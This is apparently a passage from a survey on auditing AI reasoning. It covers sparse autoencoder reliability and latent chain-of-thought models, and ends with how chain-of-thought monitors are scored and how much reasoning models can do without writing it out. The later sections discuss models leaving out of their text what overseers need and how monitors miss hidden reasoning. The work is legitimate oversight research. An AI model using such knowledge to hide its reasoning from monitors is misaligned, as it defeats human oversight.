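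Learning the dictionary is harder still, because the auditor has to work out the directions and the strengths from the same data, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt an older theorem that covers this case. It requires exact reconstruction, at most $k$ active directions in every example, and dictionaries in which no two different sparse combinations give the same state. There is then a set of

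$$k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples that determines a dictionary of $d$ directions up to order and scale. For $d = 16$ and $k = 3$ that is $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ examples. For 4,096 directions with 40 active it is more than $10^{194}$, which no dataset will ever contain. The number is sufficient and probably far from necessary. In a test with $d = 16$ and $k = 3$, Song and colleagues used only 50,000 examples, and a TopK autoencoder, which keeps exactly the $k$ strongest directions, learned directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 0.63.

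### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

The dictionary theorems concern the best possible solution, but a sparse autoencoder also needs an encoder that can find it and training that reaches it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimal solution for a simple type that encodes and decodes with the same matrix. In one example, three factors have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The model stores them as two numbers, the first factor and the second minus the third, so the state is $(0.5,\ 0.2)$. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for the three factors. An auditor would conclude that the first factor is the strongest and the third is absent, when the first is the weakest and the third is 0.8.

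Cui and colleagues also prove that the optimal solution recovers the factors exactly as they become so sparse that more than one is almost never active. This solution is unique if the dictionary has the right size. Reasoning is unlikely to be that sparse, since a step such as $8 \times 2$ involves at least two numbers and an operation.

Training can also get stuck in a poor solution. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give an example with two factors and two units, in which one unit responds to both factors and the other never responds. The autoencoder reconstructs both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, and no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves the result. They also show that an autoencoder can reach zero loss, measured by an approximation that treats factors one at a time,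 without recovering any of the true factors. They propose fixing some of the learned directions to known ones, which requires the auditor to know a few factors in advance.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a procedure for adjusting the encoder's thresholds recovers all the factors when the data follow a given statistical model. This is compatible with the negative results, which rest on different assumptions about the data and the training. An auditor can't easily check which assumptions a real hidden state meets.

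In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compare two training runs on the same data with each other instead of with the true factors, so an auditor can check whether they agree. They distinguish agreement on the dictionary from agreement on the strengths. The first does not imply the second, because two autoencoders could share all three directions and still assign them different strengths for the state $(1.6,\ 0.8)$.

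Their main theorem uses a relaxed form of a condition from signal processing. For the directions active in any two observed examples taken together, the length of $Dz$ must stay close to the length of $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

The classical version of the condition must hold for every possible combination of directions, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. If two autoencoders satisfy the relaxed version, reconstruct every state with little error and are given sufficiently varied combinations of directions, their dictionaries and strengths nearly match, apart from order and sign. The remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

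Nelson and colleagues then changed the standard TopK autoencoder in three steps. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty that favours the condition above, and gave the encoder five rounds of calculation instead of one. The table gives the overlap between two runs, which is the number of directions active in both divided by the number active in either:

| Version | Error, artificial data | Overlap, artificial data | Error, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
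|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| With the longer encoder as well | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, two runs of the full recipe agree almost perfectly, as the theorem predicts when the error is close to zero. On states from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same recipe has the lowest error but also the lowest overlap between runs, and the version without the penalty is the most stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The error of 0.148 is also well above zero, so the theorem guarantees little here.

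### The same data with different random seeds

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in this seed. They paired the directions of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A direction counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. For Pythia-160M, 42% of about 32,000 directions were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

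Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched directions only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an average run's directions still appeared in no other run. Overlap between runs fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. The unshared directions were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the second autoencoder had no counterpart for it.

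*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder, which they found more stable.

Song and colleagues argue that the pessimism is excessive, because TopK autoencoders trained on language models reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. But many directions could still have no good match at that average, and it measures only the dictionary. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, standard TopK runs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.81, but their active directions for the same state overlapped by only 0.40.

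In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, and counted how often each direction from one run had a close match in the others. On average, a direction had a match in about 75% of the other runs, though this test compared only decoder weights and is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's. Most directions reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

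The unstable directions mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them made little difference to its next-token accuracy, even when the researchers removed four for every stable one to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Many were active on fragments of words or punctuation. As a group, the unstable directions covered much the same region of the space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to find the same region but divide it up differently. This resembles the two Gaussians, where the data determine the plane but not the axes.

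That is reassuring for someone who wants a general picture of the model. An auditor worried about rare misbehaviour should be more careful, because a direction that is rarely active can have little average effect and still matter a great deal when it is active.

### Comparisons with random baselines

Two autoencoders could make the same mistake, so agreement between runs would not prove that the directions are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on artificial states of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for 67% of the variation in the states. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered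 43% and the others 7% to 9%, although all four accounted for 71% of the variation. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common.

Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines whose training was restricted. One baseline keeps the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another does the same for the encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, can change each direction only if its cosine similarity with the starting value stays at or above 0.8. On states from Gemma 2 2B, the strongest baselines nearly matched full training. Automatic interpretability scores were 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for full training, accuracy at detecting a concept from a single direction was 0.69 and 0.72, and scores for editing one fact without disturbing others were 0.73 and 0.72.

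The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of length 0.6. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. With a frozen decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of directions had interpretability scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders. That seems fair, since passing a test is little evidence that a trained dictionary has found the model's factors if a mostly random one can pass it too.

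Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. In many cases, the automatic descriptions of the directions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, possibly because text already consists of many separate, rarely used pieces and a random network preserves much of this structure. In the trained models, but not in the random copies, a wider variety of tokens activated each direction in later layers, as one would expect if the model forms more abstract concepts there.

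### The use of a description that is not unique

Given their results, Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's directions as a useful way to divide up the space of hidden states, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. There may also be no single correct list. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that some concepts lie on curved surfaces instead of along single directions. If a model arranges the months in a circle, for example, one autoencoder might cover the circle with directions near January, May and September, and another with directions near March, July and November. Both sets would be valid, but the individual directions in either set would be hard to interpret on their own.

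On this view, the tool should look for the whole surface. *Block-sparse featurizers* do this by learning groups of directions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) trained ten of them on the same artificial data. They recovered line segments, spheres, helices and doughnut shapes in almost every run, but whether they recovered other shapes depended on the random seed. They recovered every shape correctly in at least one run, so a failure in a single run doesn't mean that the method can never find that shape.

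How much the lack of uniqueness matters depends on what an auditor claims. If she finds a direction that responds to deception, and changing it alters the model's behaviour as predicted, that result stands even if another autoencoder would have divided the space differently. But if she finds no such direction and reports that the model has no representation of deception, her conclusion may depend on the random seed. Training more autoencoders reduces this risk, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiment a ninth run would still have found thousands of directions that the first eight had missed.

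## Whether decoded steps are the ones the model uses

An auditor learns little about a model's reasoning from a factor the model doesn't use, even if the data determine that factor uniquely. Researchers have tested whether the model uses such factors most closely in Coconut and CODI, but disagree about what the results mean. The dispute began with a claim that latent thoughts allow a kind of reasoning that written steps do not.

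### The claim of parallel search

Hao and colleagues built ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which made-up categories form a network. A small puzzle might state that Tom is a bompus, that every bompus is both a wumpus and a timpus, that every wumpus is a zhorpus and that every timpus is a yumpus, and then ask whether Tom is a zhorpus. A model that writes out its steps has to choose between wumpus and timpus, and only wumpus leads to zhorpus. A hidden state could hold a mixture of both, and the next hidden state could hold a mixture of everything that follows from either. This would be breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time, and Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut does it.

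Coconut, using GPT-2, solved 97.0% of the puzzles, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its steps and 76.7% for one that answered directly. Hao and colleagues also stopped the latent reasoning partway, made the model continue in words, and measured the probability it gave to each category that could come next. After one latent thought, most of the probability was on one category, with some on the second and third most likely. After two, the probability was more concentrated, so the model may have been ruling out branches.

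Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how such a search could run. If $R_i$ is the set of categories reachable in $i$ steps and $e_v$ is the vector for category $v$, the $i$-th latent thought can be the average

$$h_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|} \sum_{v \in R_i} e_v$$

According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the latent thoughts of a two-layer model trained from scratch on a modified ProsQA pointed more towards reachable categories than towards unreachable ones.

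### Cutting the latent reasoning short

If a model searches in its latent thoughts, it should do worse with fewer of them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by inserting the marker that ends latent reasoning after anywhere from zero to five of the usual six thoughts. They recorded how many thoughts the model needed before its answer stopped changing, and did the same with written steps. The table gives the averages as a percentage of the full reasoning:

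| Base model | Problems | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GSM8k (arithmetic) | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2 | ProsQA (logic) | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 | PrOntoQA (logic) | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8k (arithmetic) | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ProsQA (logic) | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PrOntoQA (logic) | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models' answers were nearly always fixed before the first latent thought. In a second test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each of the six thoughts with the average thought at that position, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic it fell by between 5.8 points (Coconut on Llama) and 31.5 points (CODI on GPT-2).

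They have another explanation for the concentrating probabilities. On ProsQA, the category that ranked first after one latent thought was the model's final answer, so the model seems to have settled on an answer early and then become more confident in it. They acknowledge that it might still search while it processes the question. On PrOntoQA it wouldn't need to search, because the right category at every fork is the one that appears most often in the question, and a model could solve every puzzle by counting. Much of Coconut's advantage over direct answers on ProsQA also disappears when both have the same training data.

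The two sides may partly be describing different models. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026), which Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite, found that models trained from scratch to use latent thoughts search ProsQA in parallel, while models fine-tuned from an ordinary language model don't. It is unclear whether the result for models trained from scratch holds beyond two layers. So the architecture seems able to learn parallel search, but the fine-tuned Coconut models that people usually study haven't learned it.

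### Searching for a known solution

Because latent thoughts matter in arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe asked whether the correct solution can be read from them. Earlier researchers had mostly inspected a few projections by eye. Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead wrote a backtracking search that starts from the last step of a worked solution and looks for each number among the ten top-ranked tokens at each position.

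In the team problem, the last step is $8 + 16 = 24$. The search checks that 24 appears where the model gives its answer, then looks for 8 and 16 in earlier latent thoughts. Since 16 comes from $8 \times 2$, the 8 and the 2 must appear before the 16, and the 3 and the 5 before the 8. The search finds the solution only if every number appears in an order the calculation allows. It ignores operators, which the projections rarely show.

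The test covered 1,194 problems, most of which had several acceptable solutions. Coconut on GPT-2 showed the original solution in 54% of the problems it answered correctly, and at least one acceptable solution in 65%. The 65% figure rose to 93% when numbers from the question did not have to appear in a latent thought. For Coconut on Llama and both CODI models, the corresponding figure was between 65% and 71% with this allowance, but only 8% to 17% without it.

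The often-quoted range of 65% to 93% therefore depends on a lenient counting rule. For three of the four models, the latent thoughts mostly hold intermediate results, and the search fills in the rest from the question. This is reasonable because the question is also part of the model's input, but it makes the test easier to pass. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took five solutions of the same length from other problems and found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases. Solutions to other problems usually contain different numbers, so wrong solutions built from the same question would have been a stricter control.

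Longer solutions were much harder to find. On GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. Some of the failures come from the search. In a problem about three people's crabs, the worked solution adds $36 + 40 = 76$ and then $76 + 46 = 122$. The model appeared to add all three numbers at once, which is equally valid but leaves no 76 to find. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

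### Verifying a solution that nobody supplied

An auditor usually has no worked solution, and the model may not have followed one anyway. For this case, Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a method they call forward chaining:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in each latent thought as the result of a step.
2. List every way to get that result from earlier results, numbers in the question and other numbers decoded nearby, using the four arithmetic operations.
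3. Test each candidate by changing one of its numbers in the question, running the model again, and checking whether the decoded result changes as the candidate predicts. Do this three times.
4. Start from the step that gives the model's answer and work backwards, linking each step to the ones that supply its numbers.

One example concerns Ali, who has 22 medals, and Izzy, who has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. CODI's third latent thought decodes to 17, which could be $22 - 5$ or $5 + 22 - 10$. To choose between these calculations, the auditor changes one number at a time. When the 22 becomes 23, both give 18, and the thought decodes to 18. When the 5 becomes 6, the first gives 16 and the second 18, and the thought decodes to 16. When the 10 becomes 20, the first still gives 17 and the second gives 7, and the thought still decodes to 17. The auditor therefore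 keeps $22 - 5 = 17$, which passes all three tests. The fifth thought gives $22 + 17 = 39$, and the answer is $39 \times 10 = 390$.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a verified solution behind 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most trustworthy, because the false candidate $5 + 22 - 10$ also passed one of its tests. Wrong answers had verified solutions much less often, by up to 62 percentage points, so a missing solution can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Switching from GPT-2 to Llama lowered Coconut's rate of verified solutions by up to 49 points but changed CODI's by at most 8.

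The method works only on problems that use a small, known set of operations and whose numbers are all different and take one token each. Of the test problems, 460 met these conditions. The method would be hard to use on logic puzzles in which most steps come out as "true" or "false". It also changes only the question, so it can't replace intervening on the thought itself.

### The same patterns without feedback

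In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the patterns people decode from latent thoughts depend on feeding hidden states back into the model. They trained Coconut and CODI models and two controls, each of which changes one part of the Coconut recipe.

The first control, pause-as-thought, has the same number of thought positions as Coconut and the same staged training, but each position receives a fixed learned vector instead of the previous hidden state. The model gets extra positions to compute in but can't pass results from the top layer back to the bottom. The second control keeps the feedback but disturbs the training order by drawing examples from another stage 30% of the time. For the decoding tests, Aswal and colleagues also forced thought positions onto an ordinary base model and a model trained only on written steps.

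They repeated the ProsQA measurement by making each model continue with the word "Every" after $k$ thoughts and comparing the probabilities of the categories $k$ steps away. With GPT-2, Coconut's top-ranked category was correct in 65% of puzzles after one thought and 93% after four. The figures for pause-as-thought, which has no feedback, were 65% and 97%, and uncertainty fell in almost the same way in both models. The apparent search therefore needs no feedback. In the control with the disturbed training order, which does have feedback, the share correct fell from 91% to 71%, although this fall did not occur with Llama.

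In arithmetic, they counted how often the vocabulary projection of a thought position showed an intermediate result from the worked solution. They also removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again. All figures are percentages:

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, thoughts removed | Positions showing a correct intermediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 62.1 |
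| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 45.4 |
| GPT-2, Coconut, disturbed order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 | 41.5 |
| Llama, pause-as-thought | 99.8 | 99.8 | 26.8 | 3.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama, Coconut | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 12.1 | 72.5 |
| Llama, Coconut, disturbed order | 99.8 | 99.8 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 9.0 |
| Llama, CODI | 99.8 | 99.8 | 44.6 | 23.5 | 30.2 |

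In these models, more readable steps did not indicate higher accuracy at arithmetic. Correct intermediate results appeared most often in the least accurate GPT-2 model and least often in the most accurate Llama model. The base Llama model, which had no training on the task, showed correct intermediate results at 30.7% of its forced positions, about as often as CODI. The GPT-2 model that had only learned to write its steps also alternated between meaningful and meaningless thoughts, a pattern other researchers had taken as a sign of how CODI calculates.

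These controls undermine any claim that feedback or CODI's distillation produces the patterns. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the model computes the decoded numbers. Pause-as-thought was trained on the same worked solutions and may well calculate intermediate results at its thought positions, within a single pass. On Llama, it scored nearly 23 points lower without those positions. An auditor who decodes an 8 from such a model could be right that the model computed an 8 but wrong about how. The untrained model's result is more worrying because it suggests that some hits are numbers the context makes likely anyway. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared correct solutions with unrelated ones inside the same model, which doesn't test for this.

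### Removing thoughts and restoring them

The ablation figures agree with the early-stopping results. Removing the latent thoughts barely affects performance on ProsQA but greatly reduces it on arithmetic. The exception is the GPT-2 model with the disturbed training order, which did better at arithmetic without them. Perhaps its mixed training preserved its ability to write out steps, and it went back to doing so when the latent thoughts were removed.

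A model that manages without its latent thoughts might still use them when they are there. To check this, Aswal and colleagues adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching that copies a hidden state from one problem into a partner problem with a different answer. If $\text{KL}_{\text{partner}}$ is the average distance between the model's word probabilities on the original problem and on the partner, and $\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}$ is that distance after the copying, the effect of the copied state is

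$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{partner}}}$$

A value of 1 means the copied state fully restored the original behaviour, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it moved the behaviour further from the original.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the average distance in arithmetic was 10.16. Copying all the latent thoughts reduced it to 3.17, an effect of $1 - 3.17/10.16 \approx 0.69$. Copying the states for the whole question had an effect of about 0.52. On ProsQA, the effect was about 0.90 for the question states and about 0.07 for the latent thoughts. The latent thoughts therefore carry a good part of the arithmetic but almost none of the logic, whether the test removes or restores them.

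The two tests sometimes give different results. Coconut on Llama scored 21 points lower in arithmetic without its latent thoughts, but copying them over restored little of the original behaviour. The model therefore needed its latent thoughts, though they weren't enough to determine what it did. Copying restored much more of the original behaviour for CODI on Llama.

### Influence in a few directions

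Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that asking whether a model uses its latent thoughts is too crude. To find where in a thought the influence lies, they measured how sensitive the error in the answer was to small changes in that thought, over many problems, and kept the directions that accounted for 95% of the sensitivity. With these directions as the columns of $B$, at right angles to each other and of length 1, they rescaled that part of the thought:

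$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,B B^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ deletes the sensitive part, and $\alpha = 10$ multiplies it by ten. Each change was compared with the same change to an equal number of random directions.

Deleting the sensitive part from Coconut on GPT-2 reduced arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while deleting random directions reduced it only to 34.6%. In CODI, deleting the sensitive part reduced accuracy from 41.8% to 35.7%, and deleting random directions reduced it to 41.6%. The sensitive part averaged 127 of 768 dimensions in Coconut and 36 in CODI. The influence is therefore concentrated, but 127 dimensions are still far too many to read by eye.

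On ProsQA, deletion changed nothing. Amplifying the sensitive part of Coconut's thoughts tenfold changed 0.2% of answers, and amplifying it a hundredfold changed 34.4%, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues take this as evidence that the thoughts retain some influence. The sensitive part makes up only 2.6% of the thought's length, so the random push was probably larger and still had almost no effect, which makes it clear that the sensitive directions are special. The result shows that the thoughts could change the answer, which is relevant to steering the model. But it is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily solves the puzzles, because a state with one component multiplied by 100 is unlike any that occurs in normal use.

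They also examined how latent thoughts change from one to the next. On GPT-2, the thoughts were nearly static on ProsQA, where they hardly mattered, and kept changing in arithmetic. But auditors can't rely on change as a sign that a model uses its thoughts, because on Llama, Coconut's arithmetic thoughts were almost static and the model still needed them.

### Interventions on single steps

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. For several models, this changed 10% to 20% of arithmetic answers or more. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some positions, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others, and the larger models were less sensitive overall. A zero vector is an unusual input,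 so some of these changes may reflect disruption rather than lost information.

They also traced how a change spreads. If $p^{(s)}$ is the model's prediction of the correct answer's words when it has to answer after step $s$, the influence of step $t$ on a later step $s$ is

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{step } t \text{ zeroed}}\big)\Big]$$

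averaged over the words of the answer and over problems. In models that write their steps, each step mainly influenced the next one. In latent models, the strongest influences often skipped steps, and in Coconut they frequently ran from an early thought straight to the last. An auditor who decodes six thoughts and presents them as six lines of working, each following from the one before, may therefore have the contents right and the connections wrong.

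Li and colleagues also report that a model's output tends to favour one answer before its hidden states have settled on it, so an early decoded answer doesn't reliably show when the model has finished reasoning.

Liang and Pan combined several tools to study CODI on problems that repeat a simple calculation and have only one valid chain of intermediate results. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, CODI represented those results in short chains but left out the middle ones in longer chains, and it carried out the last step while producing the answer. That fits the drop in recovered solutions as problems get longer.

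### Agreement, disagreement and model size

The experiments agree that fine-tuned latent models hardly need their latent thoughts for ProsQA but do need them for a good deal of arithmetic. In December 2025, Zhang, Tang and colleagues argued in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that such models take shortcuts, because performance held up when the researchers disturbed or removed Coconut's thoughts. Later work supports them on logic puzzles, but their conclusion doesn't extend to every task.

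Dilgren and Wiegreffe differ from Aswal and colleagues mainly over what decoding can establish. Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat a decoded solution as a plausible hypothesis that may help with monitoring even if nobody has proved that the model uses it. Aswal and colleagues worry that such hypotheses are too easy to produce. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much harm a false explanation would do. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate some false explanations, but they are unacceptable to someone certifying that a model has no hidden aim.

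Training, as well as the task, affects whether a model needs its thoughts and whether anyone can read them. Disrupting the order of Coconut's training stages changed both. Aswal and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so some of the difference between logic and arithmetic could come from training. Nearly all the models also learned from worked solutions, so Cywinski and colleagues' doubt about reading models trained without them applies here too.

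The models are also very small. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and the largest model in these three studies has about 4 billion. Each uses six latent thoughts on problems that a bigger model might solve in a single pass. Li and colleagues found less sensitivity in larger models, and Chang and colleagues found that removing all the latent thoughts changed only about a tenth of answers. But those tests kept the problems the same while the models got stronger, so they don't establish that latent thoughts matter less as models grow. A frontier model with hundreds of latent thoughts would probably use them on a problem too hard for one pass, and none of these experiments shows whether those thoughts would be readable.

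### An order for the tests

These results suggest that an auditor should leave decoding until fairly late in the audit. For example, she might want to establish how a latent model gets from 3, 5 and 2 to 24 when it solves the team problem.

1. She first tests necessity. She removes the latent thoughts, or replaces them with averages, over many similar problems. If accuracy holds up, she copies thoughts between problems to see whether they have any effect when present. If they have none, she should look for the reasoning in the layers that process the question.
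2. She then needs a matched control, ideally a model with the same data and training stages but no feedback. If she can't train one, she can at least run her decoder on the base model and search for wrong solutions that use the same numbers.
3. Only then does she decode. If 8 and 16 turn up clearly more often than the controls would lead her to expect, she has a hypothesis about the steps.
4. Finally, she writes down what an intervention should do before she tries it, and compares the result with a random change of similar size.

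The last test can also show how the steps connect. Suppose she replaces the 8 in the third latent thought with a 9. If the model uses that thought both when it doubles to get the number of recruits and when it adds up the total, the answer should become $9 + 18 = 27$. If only the final addition uses it, the answer should be $9 + 16 = 25$, and if only the doubling does, $8 + 18 = 26$. An answer of 24 would mean either that the model takes its 8 from somewhere else or that it has another route to the total, and she would have to block the other routes to find out which.

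## Whether limits on hidden computation keep reasoning readable

A limit on hidden depth restricts how many steps a model can take in a row without writing. An auditor could skip most of these tests if that forced the model to write out its reasoning, but the model might still achieve a lot in those steps, or leave out of its text what an overseer needs to know. Researchers can measure both. These measurements became more urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has a fairly modest depth, according to the company, and less monitorable reasoning than its predecessor.

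### What models can do without writing

The simplest way to measure unwritten reasoning is to make a model answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, did this with questions that combine several facts. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and its first word must be "radon". In earlier studies, models had mostly failed at such questions unless they had memorised the combination of facts or found a shortcut.

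Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions right and 34% of the three-fact ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Adding a third fact cut Gemini's score by a little under half and Opus 4's by more than three-quarters. Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5, so the ability doesn't rise with every release.

Astra goes much further. Subramani chose chained questions that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers badly. Astra was good at some, passable at others and bad at the rest. Because he chose questions that Sol fails, the examples illustrate the improvement but don't measure its size.

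*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test suite, so few tasks are hard enough to show where it begins to fail. The same researchers had earlier used models up to April 2026 to forecast that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for Astra, from mathematics alone, is 30 minutes. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of entries in a table or working out what a character in a story wrongly believes.

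People are slow at many things a network does in one step, so half an hour of human work does not equal half an hour of hidden deliberation. Still, these results count against the hope that a fixed depth will keep unwritten reasoning weak. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, a model from 2023, then what models can do within a given depth has probably grown much faster than depth has.

A model with limited depth can still do some tasks with many steps without writing them down. Suppose someone makes sixteen swaps among three cups and the model has to say where the ball ends up. Any two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement of the cups, so a network can combine the sixteen swaps into eight rearrangements, then four, then two, then one. That takes four rounds of computation instead of the sixteen needed to follow the swaps one at a time, and a thousand swaps would take only ten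 rounds. Stored knowledge shortens other tasks, since a model that has already learned the combined result of two steps can do them as one. A depth limit reliably restricts only calculations without such shortcuts, and nobody has a list of which dangerous plans require such calculations. A company that kept its models' depth constant would therefore still have to measure what each new model can do without writing out its steps.

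### How researchers measure monitorability

A model that could solve a problem silently may still write down how it did so. To find out how informative the text is, Guan and colleagues released a set of tests in 2025 that other researchers have since adopted. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning but not the final answer, and tries to infer something about the first model's behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types:

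- Intervention tests run the same questions with and without an outside influence, such as a hint. If the influence changes the answers, the monitor should be able to find it in the reasoning.
- Process tests check whether the reasoning contains the steps a solution requires. The physics questions used for this come with the theorems that lead to the answer.
- Outcome tests ask the monitor to predict a property of the final response, such as whether the model misbehaves.

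Intervention tests resemble the hint experiments on faithfulness, but the scoring also counts false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the usual score as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 answers influenced by a hint, and wrongly flags 10 of 100 others, scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. One that flags everything scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, and one that flags half of all answers at random scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ on average.

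A model's answers vary from run to run, which can make a useless hint look effective. If a model is right half the time and the hint does nothing, about 8% of questions will still show at least six more correct answers in 30 tries with the hint than in 30 without it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows Guan and colleagues in dealing with this. It uses 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without, and keeps the responses used to select questions separate from those used for scoring. Using the same responses for both would have favoured questions on which luck had exaggerated the effect.

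A low score can mean that the model is hiding something, or that the monitor misses what the text shows. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* notes that Guan and colleagues found longer chains of thought generally easier to monitor, so a model that needs fewer words for the same problem may score lower because it gives the monitor less to read. A high score on hints is limited evidence that long plans would be readable, because following a hint takes hardly any reasoning. The process tests come closer to testing the claim behind depth limits, which is that difficult reasoning has to appear in the text.

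### More loops in the same model

Two models of different depth usually also differ in training data, so either could explain a difference in monitorability. Looped transformers allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can add depth by running the same weights through more loops. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) did this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* with two Ouro models from ByteDance, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. The larger has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. The researchers also ran both models with six and eight loops.

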